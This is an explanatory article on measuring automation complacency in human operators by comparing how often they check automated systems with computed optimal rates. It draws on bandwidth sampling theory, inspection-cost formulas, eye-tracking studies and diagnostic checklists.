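# Measuring automation complacency by comparing how often operators check with how often they should

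## What does it mean to say that an operator checks automation too rarely?

In human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, automation complacency means poor monitoring of an automated system by the person who is supposed to watch over it. Accident investigators have cited it as a contributing factor in major transport and medical accidents. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) describes it as "sub-optimal monitoring". This description assumes that some amount of monitoring would have been optimal, but investigators who call an operator complacent have seldom worked out what that amount was.

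### The operator as supervisor

The setting is usually what engineers call supervisory control, in which a computer runs the process and a person gives it instructions, watches that it carries them out and takes over when something fails. Airline pilots using autopilot and control-room operators in chemical plants both work this way. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described leaving the operator responsible for abnormal conditions as the "classic" approach, and argued that automation may expand the problems with the human operator rather than eliminate them.

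The engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki (2018) writes in *監視制御は楽ではない* ("Supervisory control is not easy") that supervisory control takes away the physical work but leaves the mental work. The operator spends hours watching for failures, which are rare in modern systems. When one happens, the operator has to quickly work out complicated causes and effects, predict what the computer will do next, and perhaps override it, often with no second try. An operator who shuts down a healthy system by mistake can also expect blame for the lost time and money.

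Most supervisors also have other things to do. A pilot talks to air traffic control and plans the descent, while a plant operator keeps a log and may run another part of the process by hand. Looking at one instrument takes time from everything else, and much of the dispute over complacency depends on this tradeoff.

Researchers say that operators "sample" a source of information when they look at it or call it up to learn the state of the system, as when a plant operator opens the display for the level in a tank. The reliability of an automated system is the share of cases in which it does its job correctly, so an aid that names the right fault in nine breakdowns out of ten is 90 percent reliable. The operator cannot tell from that figure which breakdowns the aid will get wrong.

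Two kinds of error can follow when the automation gets a case wrong. In an omission error, the operator misses a problem because the automation did not announce it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) gives the example of a pilot on autopilot who does not correct a slow drift in altitude because no alert sounds, although the altimeter reading plainly differs from the flight plan. In a commission error, the operator follows the automation's advice when it is wrong. The paper cites a 1992 simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, in which an automated checklist instructed pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of the pilots did so, compared with a quarter when using a traditional checklist.

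A commission error can come about in two ways, so the 75 percent error rate alone does not show how badly those pilots checked. Jovchevski and colleagues separate operators who follow a wrong cue without consulting the evidence against it from operators who consult the evidence and follow the cue anyway. Only the first group has checked too little; the second gave the machine's advice too much weight, and looking at the instruments more often would not obviously have helped. Telling the two groups apart requires a record of what the operators looked at.

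### Complacency as a state of mind

Early definitions described complacency as the operator's state of mind. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects incident reports from pilots and controllers, defined it as "self-satisfaction" that may lead to "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Earl Wiener, a psychologist who studied airline cockpits, called it a state marked by a "low index of suspicion". He doubted the term, and titled a 1981 paper "Complacency: is the term useful for air safety?" *Complacency as a Causal Factor in Accidents* (Innes-Jones, 2012) quotes a long passage from that paper, in which Wiener argues that complacency "is caused by the very things that should prevent accidents". He meant experience, training and knowledge, which in his view lead crews to hurry through checklists and stop watching their instruments closely.

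This description has serious problems as a basis for measurement. Nobody can observe self-satisfaction directly, so an investigator tends to infer it from a missed fault and then use it to explain the same fault. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made a version of this complaint in 2004. According to Innes-Jones, they argued that the existing definitions replace one label with another (overconfidence, boredom, trust) without giving a psychological mechanism. They thought the component behaviours, such as diverted attention or failure to gather information, explained more than the umbrella term did.

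The NASA definition is also hard to apply because it refers to an "unjustified" assumption without giving a standard for how vigilant an operator should be. If a system works properly on 999 occasions in 1,000, an operator who assumes that it is working has excellent grounds for doing so but will occasionally be wrong. Deciding whether the assumption was unjustified requires knowing how reliable the system was, how harmful a failure would be and what else the operator had to attend to.

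Attitudes are also a poor guide to what people do. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, studied clinicians who read mammograms with the help of software that marks suspicious areas. On some cases, some readers made more errors with the software than without it, and this could happen even when readers said they mistrusted the tool. Alberdi and colleagues offer several explanations that don't involve complacency. For example, false prompts take time to examine, so a reader who conscientiously checks every mark may not finish searching the rest of the image. The questionnaire that Merritt and colleagues developed measures a person's general tendency to be complacent across many situations, which may be worth knowing when choosing or training staff, but it cannot show whether a given operator looked at a given gauge often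 enough.

Investigators still use the word. When Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch reviewed accidents and incidents involving track workers back to 2005, "complacency and over familiarity" was the most common factor, present in 75 percent of them. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, cites that figure and adds that the label may simply have been convenient. It also describes a 2015 near miss at Bessacarr, near Doncaster. A team had walked back from its work site without incident while trains were still running, then had the near miss when it did the same after lunch. The whole team agreed that complacency had played a part. The case did not involve automation, but it shows how the word gets applied. The team took no line blockage on either walk, but complacency was identified only after the near miss.

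### Moray and Inagaki's comparison with an optimum

In 2000 Inagaki and the psychologist Neville Moray proposed a different procedure, which Moray restated in a short 2003 paper. The researcher works out how often an operator should sample each source of information in the task, then compares that with how often the operator does sample it. An operator who samples less often than the optimum is complacent, and one who samples more often is skeptical. Moray called an operator who matches the optimum eutactic, from the Greek for "well ordered".

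The scheme defines complacency by observable behaviour and doesn't assume that more checking is always better. A skeptical operator wastes attention that other tasks need by checking too often. People can make a similar error with automated advice. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) reports an experiment with 127 participants in which people working with a diagnostic aid performed worse than they would have with an optimal strategy, and it connects such shortfalls with a tendency to use aids too little.

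Moray and Inagaki base their case for an optimal checking rate on the limits of attention. A person with several tasks cannot watch everything continuously, so they should look often at things that change quickly or go wrong often, and seldom at things that do neither. Highly reliable automation belongs in the second group, so an operator who rarely looks at it may be checking it as often as they should. The right rate also differs between systems. In *Trust but Verify*, written for airline crews, Bhana (2010) notes that some automated systems need extensive monitoring while others run almost independently.

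So even an optimal checker will miss some failures. Suppose that a fault in an automated pump shows on a gauge for only ten seconds. Such faults are rare and the operator has other pressing duties, so the best overall plan is to glance at the gauge every thirty seconds. A fault that begins at a random moment has a one in three chance of being seen, so an operator who follows the plan perfectly will miss about two in three. More frequent glances would catch more faults, but if the plan is the best one, the harm from neglecting other work would outweigh the benefit. An observer who saw only the missed faults would probably call this operator complacent, but by Moray and Inagaki's standard the operator is eutactic. The same reasoning counts against the first laboratory experiments reported to show complacency, since their evidence was missed failures.

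Moray and Inagaki also had a moral reason for caution. In a passage that Aerossurance quotes, they wrote that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the failure may be "the fault of poor systems design". If a display shows a fault for only ten seconds, the remedy may be an alarm that stays on until somebody responds. In a related account, which Alberdi and colleagues summarise, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon argued that operators know an imperfect aid makes mistakes but depend on it anyway to save mental effort for other tasks, especially when workload is high.

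Whether operators who check too rarely are to blame is still unsettled. Jovchevski and colleagues hold that an operator who follows an automated cue without consulting readily available evidence is plausibly negligent, and that in high-stakes work this may be a moral failure. They make an exception for errors caused by an unreasonable workload, which they don't count as automation bias. In doing so they concede much of Moray and Inagaki's point, because it is hard to judge whether a workload leaves reasonable room for checking without some idea of how much checking the job required and how long it would have taken.

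Comparing an operator's checking with the optimum does not show why the two differ, however. Innes-Jones describes reduced monitoring as a calculated decision, in which the operator weighs the benefit of a lighter workload against the risk of an automation failure. That decision depends on the risk as the operator perceives it, so someone who has never seen the system fail may greatly underestimate the risk and check too rarely despite reasoning sensibly. Moray and Inagaki would call this operator "complacent", even if the operator was not self-satisfied. Readers who understand the word in its everyday sense, rather than this narrower one, will take it as an accusation that the measurement does not support.

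### The working definition of 2010

Ten years later, the idea of a standard had entered the mainstream account of complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experimental literature and drew from it a working definition with three parts: a human operator is monitoring an automated system, the operator checks it less often than some standard or optimum requires, and this has an observable effect on performance, typically a malfunction that the operator fails to notice.

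The second part of the 2010 definition is Moray and Inagaki's condition. The third part also requires the poor monitoring to have a visible consequence, so the two approaches can disagree. Suppose an operator checks the automation half as often as is optimal during a shift in which nothing fails. This operator is complacent under Moray and Inagaki's scheme but does not fully meet the 2010 definition. If complacency is a kind of behaviour, whether an operator has shown it should not depend on luck. But a shortfall that never affects performance might also be a sign that the standard is too high. Both approaches agree that an operator who samples optimally and still misses a failure is not complacent.

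Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automation for their attention. Moray and Inagaki thought that rare checking might be rational under those same conditions. The finding does not settle whether they were right, because competing work can make an operator check less often than is optimal and can also lower the optimal rate itself. Separating the two effects requires calculating that optimal rate.

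Innes-Jones objects that the definition is too narrow to be much use to an accident investigator. It applies only where somebody is monitoring an automated system, the optimal behaviour is known, and the monitoring can be tied to the system's performance. A construction worker without a hard hat meets none of these conditions. Innes-Jones would drop the word "complacency" and speak of how people perceive and tolerate risk, which may well be better vocabulary for general safety work. The narrowness is an advantage in a laboratory, where an experimenter can design the task to meet all three conditions.

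The computed standard is called a normative benchmark, and checking less than it requires is undersampling. Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, trace the early standards to signal processing, where a theorem gives the rate at which one must sample a changing signal to follow it. Such a benchmark is a frequency, which suits a pilot who repeatedly scans the same dials. For an operator deciding whether to act on an automated aid's diagnosis, a more natural benchmark is a list of the readings that would show whether the diagnosis is right. Checking too rarely then means acting before looking at enough of those readings.

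## Why do missed failures not prove that an operator checked too rarely?

The best-known laboratory evidence for complacency comes from an experiment that counted missed failures but set no benchmark for how often operators should check. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had forty people use a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. Participants had two manual tasks, keeping a drifting marker on target (tracking) and pumping fuel between tanks to hold the levels steady (fuel management). A computer routine monitored a set of engine gauges for occasional malfunctions, and participants had to step in only when it missed one.

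The share of malfunctions that the routine detected stayed constant for some participants, at either 87.5 or 56.25 percent, and switched between those two levels every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes with the automation, participants with constant reliability were doing much worse at catching the malfunctions that the routine missed. They caught 33 percent of them, compared with 82 percent for participants with variable reliability. When watching the gauges was their only job, people caught nearly all of these malfunctions, whether reliability was constant or variable.

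The malfunctions were easy enough to see, because people with nothing else to do saw almost all of them. Both groups had the same manual work, so workload alone can't explain the misses. Something about a routine that always behaved the same way led people to look at the gauges less, or to notice less when they looked.

The experiment does not show that the constant-reliability group checked too little, because Parasuraman and colleagues recorded which failures people caught but not how often they looked at the gauges. The near-perfect score in the single-task condition is not a standard for the other conditions. A person with no other work loses nothing by staring at the gauges, and so should check them as much as possible. When people also have to do tracking and fuel management, every look takes time from those tasks. Perhaps the constant-reliability group looked too seldom, or perhaps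 the variable-reliability group, faced with automation whose reliability kept changing, looked more often than it should have given its other work.

### Experiments with a single failure

The automation in the 1993 experiment was very poor. Even at its better setting, it missed one malfunction in eight, which no airline would accept. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman published an experiment in which the automation failed only once. Participants were more likely to miss the failure when it came late in the session or when they had other tasks to do.

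Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, reported two studies in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. Part of the work tested whether they would catch a single failure over three sessions. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired their monitoring, which also got worse as they gained experience with the system and when the displays took more mental effort. As reliability increased, people trusted the system more and monitored it less well. Bailey's (2004) dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, also found poorer monitoring among people who reported more confidence in automation and more frequent use of it.

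These studies measure monitoring by whether participants catch failures. When there is only one failure to catch, this is an especially weak guide to how often someone looked, because each participant yields a single yes or no. The relationship with reliability is also ambiguous, because the best rate of checking may itself be lower for a system that hardly ever fails. Results for the harder displays are ambiguous too, because each check takes longer and so fewer checks are worth making.

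### What a detection rate can hide

In the invented pump-gauge example, an operator who followed the best plan and looked every thirty seconds caught only one in three ten-second faults. If thirty such operators took part in a single-failure experiment, about twenty would miss the failure, even though none of them checked too rarely.

It is also impossible to work backwards from the detection rate to the rate of checking without further assumptions. Suppose that an operator looks at regular intervals of *T* seconds, that a fault shows for *d* seconds (where *d* is no longer than *T*), and that an operator who looks while the fault is showing notices it with probability *q*. Then

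chance of catching the fault = *q* × *d* / *T*.

If faults last ten seconds, an operator who checks every thirty seconds and always notices a fault that is present will catch a third of them. An operator who checks every fifteen seconds but notices only half of the faults present will also catch a third. If the best interval is thirty seconds, the second operator is skeptical by Moray and Inagaki's standard, because they check twice as often as is optimal. If the rest of the job became easier and the best interval fell to fifteen seconds, the first operator would count as complacent, despite checking as often and catching as many faults as before.

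The same formula gives a rough sense of what the 1993 percentages could mean. If every malfunction had shown for ten seconds, and people had looked at regular intervals and always noticed a malfunction when they looked, then detecting 33 percent of malfunctions would correspond to looking every thirty seconds, and detecting 82 percent to looking about every twelve. But the percentages alone aren't enough to tell which rate is right for someone who also has to steer a marker and pump fuel.

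*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review, concluded that both experts and novices show complacency and that simple practice does not overcome it. This is often a reason to take complacency seriously, and it shows that the misses are not a beginner's mistake. But one would expect roughly the same result if some of the misses occurred even when operators followed a sensible plan for checking, because practice would not remove those either.

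### Is a fall from manual performance enough?

Defenders of these experiments can reasonably reply that nobody needs to calculate how often operators should check, because people's performance without automation provides a baseline. If people catch a problem when they do the job by hand but miss it when a machine is helping, the machine has made them worse at monitoring.

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, provide a good test because they studied experienced air traffic controllers. In a simulation of Free Flight, a proposed arrangement in which controllers would share decisions with pilots, an automated aid warned the controllers about aircraft on conflicting paths. Controllers performed better and had a lower workload when the aid was reliable. When it was inaccurate, they detected a particular conflict better without it.

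This result is important for anyone designing such an aid, but it is incomplete evidence that operators check too little. Suppose that controllers working by hand catch 90 of every 100 conflicts. An aid flags 96 of the 100, and controllers using it catch 95 of those 96 but only one of the four it misses. Their detection rate on those four falls from 90 percent to 25 percent, but over all 100 conflicts they catch 96 instead of 90. An experiment that tests people only on the aid's failures measures the harm from relying on it but not the benefit, so it can't show whether they relied on it too much.

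The manual baseline also comes from a different job, in which the person watching the gauges is the only protection against every malfunction. If an automated routine handles seven malfunctions in eight, each look at the gauges is only about an eighth as likely to reveal something the person needs to deal with. Someone who kept checking at the manual rate would probably be neglecting other work. How far this reasoning applies to the 1993 task is disputable, because *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* modeled a multi-task flight simulation and derived an optimal checking rate that does not depend on the automation's reliability.

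The reply is stronger when the comparison holds the job constant. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* describes an experiment with the same three tasks as in 1993, spread over three 30-minute sessions. In the middle of the second session, the experimenters gave the engine gauges back to some participants for ten minutes, then returned them to the automation. In one group everyone got this treatment, and in another only the participants who had been monitoring poorly did. Detection of automation failures had been low in all the groups before the treatment, and it improved significantly afterwards in both groups that received it.

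In this experiment the gauges, the manual tasks and the automation were the same before and after the ten minutes of manual control, so the optimal amount of checking should have been the same too. Since detection changed, people can't have been monitoring optimally both times. This argument avoids the main weakness of the comparison with manual work. Undersampling in the earlier period is a natural explanation, but there are others. Ten minutes of practice may have made people better at recognising a malfunction when they looked, even if they looked no more often. They may also have checked too much for a while afterwards, taking attention away from the tracking task.

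Even a full set of detection results does not show why operators missed failures. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) presents a computer model made of simple connected units that learn from experience. The model reproduces the basic fall in monitoring performance, the effects of variable reliability and task complexity, and the recovery after a period of manual control. If a fairly simple learning process can produce all of these results, they give no special support to the idea that operators became self-satisfied.

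### What eye tracking adds

The obvious remedy is to record where people look. Metzger and Parasuraman did this and found that controllers who missed the conflict had made fewer fixations (pauses in which the eyes rest on one place) on the radar display than controllers who caught it. This is much better evidence than a missed failure alone, because it connects the miss to a difference in looking.

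This result still doesn't show that the controllers who missed the conflict looked too rarely, since Metzger and Parasuraman had no optimal rate to compare them with. Grouping people by outcome also creates a difference in how often they looked when chance plays a part. If thirty operators all aim to check the pump gauge about every thirty seconds, but their timing varies, those who catch the fault will tend to be those who happened to look more often around that time. Chance would be an unlikely explanation for a large and lasting difference. Even then, the people who looked less might have been checking at the optimal rate and the others too often.

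*Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to testing whether operators check as often as they should. Ninety-six people monitored several automated displays at once, with reliabilities of 70, 85 and 95 percent, under both high and low workload. They spread their visual attention fairly evenly over the displays. A display that is 70 percent reliable fails six times as often as one that is 95 percent reliable, so if the failures are equally harmful and equally easy to see, operators should probably look at the less reliable display more often. The even split therefore suggests that people divided their attention badly or had not learned which displays were less reliable. It doesn't show whether they gave too little attention to the automation overall.

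More recent work uses automation that almost never fails. In one experiment, 73 people watched three automated search feeds for 40 minutes, during which the automation missed one target and raised one false alarm. Only 34 percent of participants identified the miss, while 67 percent identified the false alarm. A general habit of checking too little can't explain this gap, because the same people produced both figures in the same session. A false alarm draws the operator's attention, but the operator has to notice a miss without an alert. Detection rates therefore depend heavily on which kind of failure the experimenter chose.

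Eye tracking in that experiment showed that people who caught the false alarm scanned in a more complex pattern in the two minutes around it than people who missed it. Participants' trust ratings fell if they detected the failures and rose if they didn't. An operator who doesn't notice a failure sees only more evidence that the system works, so poor monitoring could plausibly sustain itself.

Bailey's finding that more trusting people monitor worse would fit with this if trust makes people look less, but there is little direct evidence that it does. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* describes empirical findings on the relationship as scarce, although earlier observations by the same researchers had suggested that people who trust automation more may look at it less.

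More looking doesn't always mean better monitoring, either. In a simulated intelligence task with 25 military students, longer and more frequent fixations on the critical areas of the screen were associated with worse performance. The correlation doesn't explain why, but people who are confused by a display may well stare at it for longer, and a simple count of fixations would make them look like the most careful monitors.

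A 1997 experiment by Duley, Westerman, Molloy and Parasuraman raises the same difficulty more sharply. They placed the automated task on top of the manual one, so that a person steering the marker was also facing the gauges. Participants still missed failures, which suggests that people can have a gauge in plain view without attending to it. An eye tracker would probably have recorded almost continuous checking, so these participants would have passed a benchmark that counted only looks.

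Li, Li and Lyu (2025) try to separate such cases by sorting the warnings that air traffic controllers miss into types, each with its own causes and eye-tracking pattern. They studied digital towers, where controllers work from camera images instead of looking out of a window. They base the types on Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, which distinguishes perceiving something, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. Checking more often may help a controller who never looked at a warning, but one who looked and misunderstood it may need a clearer display.

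Experimenters can get a clearer record of checking by hiding each reading until the operator asks for it, as in the AutoCAMS process-control experiments. But some operators in those experiments opened the right readings and still accepted a wrong diagnosis.

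## How can a correct checking rate be computed?

Researchers have derived standards for checking from how fast a reading changes, from how much is lost by looking and by missing a fault, from models of how people divide their gaze among displays, and from lists of the readings that would confirm a diagnosis. These standards make different assumptions, so an operator can meet one but not another.

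### Looking as often as the signal requires

The oldest standard comes from communications engineering. The sampling theorem, usually credited to Harry Nyquist and Claude Shannon, gives the rate at which one must measure a varying signal to reconstruct it. If the signal's bandwidth, the frequency of its fastest component, is *W* cycles a second, one must measure it at least 2*W* times a second. From the 1950s, the psychologist John Senders applied this idea to people watching instruments.

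Suppose the fastest swings of a tank level take 20 seconds. The bandwidth is then 0.05 cycles a second, so the operator should look 0.1 times a second, or once every ten seconds. Someone who looked only every 20 seconds would see such a swing at the same point each time, and the level would seem not to move.

This standard assumes that the operator needs to know the reading at every moment, learns only its current value from each look, and remembers that value perfectly until the next look. The theorem also reconstructs the reading at each moment from measurements taken before and after it, whereas an operator has to judge the present from past looks alone.

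Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, describe Senders's first published test, in which five undergraduates watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days. The pointers moved randomly, with bandwidths from 0.08 to 0.64 cycles a second, and the students pressed a key whenever one crossed a threshold. Film of their eyes gave an almost perfectly straight line:

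looks per second = 0.05 + 2.44 × *W*.

This is slightly above the theoretical 2*W*. Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, then reported further experiments for NASA, in which five high-school students watched six dials. As before, people looked more at faster dials, and Senders and colleagues thought the results strongly supported the theory. But the line was much flatter, at 0.18 + 0.61 × *W*, with less than a third of the slope the theorem requires.

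For the fastest of the six dials (0.48 cycles a second), an observer should look 0.96 times a second, but the fitted line gives only 0.47. For the slowest (0.03 cycles a second), the required rate is 0.06 looks a second, and the line gives 0.20. In Moray and Inagaki's terms, the students were complacent about the fastest dial and skeptical about the slowest.

The bandwidths in each set of dials add up to 1.2 cycles a second, so each set required 2.4 looks a second in total. Greater total demand therefore can't explain the change. People made about 3.1 looks a second with four dials and 1.8 with six, according to the fitted lines. Senders suggested that people forgot the state of the very slow dials and checked them again, which left less time for the fast ones.

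### The 2018 replication

Because ten people is a small sample for a theory of attention, Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 university students. Each student watched seven 90-second videos of six moving dials and pressed the spacebar whenever a dial crossed its threshold, while a camera recorded their gaze 2,000 times a second. The slope was 0.61 in the first video and 0.68 in the last, very close to the result from the 1960s. These students had practiced for 20 seconds with a single dial, whereas Senders had trained his for at least ten hours.

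The agreement is good evidence that people look this way, but it doesn't show that they should look at a rate of 2*W*. The students caught only about half of the crossings. They did worst on the slowest dial, where they caught 31 percent, even though they looked at it at least twice as often as the theorem requires. Evidently, an observer can meet the bandwidth standard and still miss a particular event.

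Eisma and colleagues also varied the layout. The slope rose to 1.00 when the fast dials were in the middle of the screen and fell to 0.44 when they were at the outer edges. The bandwidths, and therefore the standard, stayed the same. An investigator who compared only the totals with 2*W* might blame the operator's attitude for a shortfall caused by the panel's layout.

The standard is also uncertain by a factor of two. If an observer can see a pointer's speed as well as its position, each look yields more information, and an extended version of the theorem requires only *W* looks a second. For the fastest dial, that means 0.48 looks a second instead of 0.96. In the easiest layout, the students looked at that dial 0.55 times a second, which is far too rarely if they read only the pointer's position but often enough if they also read its speed.

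The students also did not look at regular intervals. They were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was at the threshold as when it was 45 degrees away. Senders and colleagues had already proposed in 1966 that the wait before the next look depends on the value last read. This is a sensible way to watch for crossings, because an observer can safely wait longer to recheck a pointer that is far from its limit and moving slowly. A standard based on the average rate could therefore classify a selective observer as complacent for skipping looks that would have provided no useful information.

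Senders had indirect evidence even earlier that people look at irregular intervals. *Human Visual Sampling Processes* (Senders, Carbonell and Ward, 1969) describes an earlier experiment in which people steered two pointers under a flashing light. They did worse at every flash rate than under steady light. If people normally looked at regular intervals, some flash rate should have let them do just as well.

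The same 1969 report describes how a designer can use the bandwidth calculation to multiply the looks per second that each instrument needs by the time each look takes, and add up the results. If each look took half a second, the 2.4 looks a second that Senders's dials required would take 1.2 seconds out of every second. Nobody can manage that, so a shortfall in checking on such a panel would be the designer's fault.

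Parasuraman and Manzey objected in their 2010 review that bandwidth is hard to compute for real systems, and that it ignores cost and value. The first problem hardly arises in the laboratory, because Eisma and colleagues built each signal from sine waves and so knew its bandwidth. In a chemical plant, someone would have to record each reading for a long time, and the bandwidth might differ between start-up and steady running. This may still be feasible, since Senders, Carbonell and Ward analysed the frequencies in a flight simulator's instrument readings. Automation faults are harder to handle, because a reading may stay flat for months and then jump, and a sudden jump contains frequencies with no upper limit.

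The more serious problem seems to be that the theorem leaves out cost and value. It prescribes the same number of looks at two gauges with the same bandwidth, even if one shows the temperature of an office and the other the pressure in a boiler.

### Balancing the cost of looking against the cost of a fault

An economic approach includes those costs in the calculation. Sheridan (1970), in *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, gave a procedure for choosing how long a supervisor should wait between looks to get the highest payoff. It assumes that the supervisor resets the controls after each look, using the best information available. One can then estimate, before each look, how much it is likely to improve the next setting, and compare that gain with the cost of looking.

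Maintenance engineers have a simpler version that needs only a little algebra. *Inspection Policies*, a chapter of the textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, covers equipment such as standby generators, which can fail unnoticed until the next test. An operator who must find faults that the automation doesn't report is in much the same position.

Suppose that each look costs *c*, that faults begin at random at a rate of *r* per second, and that an undetected fault costs *k* for every second it lasts. An operator who looks every *T* seconds spends *c*/*T* per second on looking. A fault is about equally likely to begin at any point between two looks, so it goes undetected for *T*/2 seconds on average and costs *kT*/2. The total is

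cost per second = *c*/*T* + *rkT*/2.

Longer intervals save on looking but let faults run for longer. The total is lowest where its derivative with respect to *T* is zero:

−*c*/*T*² + *rk*/2 = 0,

which gives

best interval = √(2*c*/(*rk*)).

If a look costs 1, faults occur at a rate of 0.001 per second (about one every 17 minutes) and an undetected fault costs 0.5 per second, the best interval between looks is √4,000, or about 63 seconds. If faults become four times rarer, the interval doubles to about 126 seconds. The formula is an approximation that works when a fault is unlikely to begin within any one interval. At the original fault rate, the exact equation in *Inspection Policies* gives 62.6 seconds instead of 63.2.

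Small errors in the checking interval add little to the total cost. In this model, waiting twice or half the optimal time raises the total cost by 25 percent, while waiting 20 percent too long raises it by less than 2 percent. An operator can therefore check well below the optimal rate and do almost no harm, which is a reason to require, as the 2010 definition does, that poor monitoring have an observable effect on performance.

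The formula makes several assumptions that may fail in practice:

- Every look reveals any fault that is present. If operators sometimes look without noticing, faults last longer than *T*/2 on average.
- Faults are equally likely at all times. For parts that wear out, *Inspection Policies* shows that the best intervals get shorter as the part ages.
- A fault lasts, and keeps doing damage at the same rate, until somebody finds it.

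The last of these assumptions fails for the invented pump-gauge fault, which shows for only ten seconds. When looks are at least ten seconds apart, each has the same chance of catching such a fault. If each also adds the same burden, the operator should look either every ten seconds or not at all. Looking every thirty seconds can be the best plan only if each extra look adds more burden as looks become more frequent, for example because they start to take time from urgent work.

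The hardest part is probably finding the right value for what an operator gives up by checking. An experimenter can set that value by paying participants for each task, but in a control room it depends on what the operator would otherwise have done with the time. Sheridan and Rouse compared people with an optimal strategy in a task of predicting a randomly driven signal. People tended to avoid long prediction intervals even when these were optimal, which looks more like excessive caution than complacency. Sheridan and Rouse also worked out which inputs would have made each person's behaviour most nearly optimal, and measured the person's error as the gap between those and the real inputs. This measure is informative when the experimenter has fixed the real inputs in advance, but a researcher free to choose the values afterwards could make almost any rate of checking look right.

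When there are several instruments, the operator must also choose which to look at next. Jaime Carbonell's queueing model from the 1960s treats the instruments as customers waiting for attention. The risk of ignoring an instrument depends on how serious it would be for its pointer to cross a limit and on the chance of that happening, which grows with the time since the last look. The best policy is always to look at the instrument with the highest risk. Senders, Carbonell and Ward tried both this model and the bandwidth model on pilots in a flight simulator. Unlike a fixed checking rate, the queueing model gives a gauge lower priority when it has just shown a safe reading.

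### Scanning models

Paul Fitts and colleagues recorded where 40 pilots looked during landings, and argued that how often pilots look at an instrument shows how important it is. Moray later pointed out that the pilots might have been looking at whichever instruments moved fastest. Fitts and colleagues had not recorded the instrument readings, so they could not tell the two explanations apart.

Christopher Wickens and colleagues developed a model called SEEV, after its four factors, that treats importance and rate of change separately. Saliency is how much a display stands out, effort is how far the eyes or head must move to reach it, expectancy is how often something is likely to happen there, and value is how much it matters to notice it. The usual form weights each factor, then adds saliency, expectancy and value and subtracts effort to predict how likely a person is to look at each display.

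One way to turn a prediction of where people look into a standard for where they should look is to keep only expectancy and value, since flashing alone does not make a light more important to check. Suppose a pilot can expect six events a minute in the view outside and one a minute on an engine display, and an engine event matters three times as much. Multiplying expectancy by value gives 6 for the view and 3 for the engine display, so the engine display should get a third of the pilot's looks.

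This calculation gives shares of attention, not a rate. It would suit results such as those of Foroughi and colleagues, whose participants spread their gaze evenly over displays of unequal reliability. But a pilot who daydreamed half the time could still divide the rest of their looks in the right proportions. To show that someone checks too little overall, a researcher would also need to specify how much looking the whole job requires.

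Whether effort belongs in the standard is debatable. A display that requires a turn of the head takes longer to check, which leaves less time for other tasks. If the standard ignores this, operators who check distant displays less often to save time will seem to be neglecting them. But if the standard allows for all the effort that operators avoid in practice, checking too rarely out of laziness will also count as correct. A reasonable compromise is to count the time a look takes but not the operator's reluctance to look.

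Eisma and colleagues add that SEEV's components are hard to separate, because fast-moving dials are also more salient and people may assume that they are more important. In a later thesis, *Visual Attention in Human−Machine Interaction* (2021), Eisma found SEEV an excellent tool for interpreting eye-tracking results but concluded that it should also include the perceptual shortcuts that people use. In one task resembling air traffic control, for example, people seemed to judge some conflicts by which of two objects was closer. These are objections to SEEV as a description of behaviour. A weakness of using it as a standard is that somebody has to decide how much each event matters, and experts may disagree.

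### Listing the readings that a diagnosis needs

When an aid proposes a diagnosis and waits for the operator to act, a researcher can analyse the task by listing the possible faults, working out how each would affect the readings, and identifying the readings that distinguish the proposed fault from the others.

Suppose that an aid reports a blocked outlet pipe on a tank. The other possible faults are a failed outlet pump and an inlet valve stuck open, and the operator can open three readings:

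| Fault | Tank level | Outflow | Pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked outlet pipe | Rising | Low | Running |
| Failed outlet pump | Rising | Low | Stopped |
| Inlet valve stuck open | Rising | Normal | Running |

All three readings are relevant parameters, meaning that they help test the diagnosis. A steady level, for instance, would mean something was wrong with the aid's diagnosis. The necessary parameters are the smaller set that the operator must check to confirm the diagnosis unambiguously. Here they are the outflow, which rules out the stuck valve, and the pump, which rules out the pump failure. An operator who opens only the level has made a check but still can't tell the three faults apart.

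This measure is more informative than a count of looks, because checking the level reading three times would not make up for never opening the pump reading. It also doesn't require estimating bandwidth or how bad a missed fault would be. The AutoCAMS experiments use a similar standard to score how fully people check an aid's diagnoses.

However, the list is only as accurate as the set of faults used to make it. Suppose the outflow gauge can stick at a low reading. Low outflow with the pump running could then mean either a stuck gauge or a blocked pipe, and operators could tell which only by checking the level, which would stay steady if the gauge were at fault. Adding this one possible fault makes the level a necessary parameter, when before it was only relevant. Operators who know the plant better than the researcher may have good reasons to open readings that are not on the list, or to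 skip some that are.

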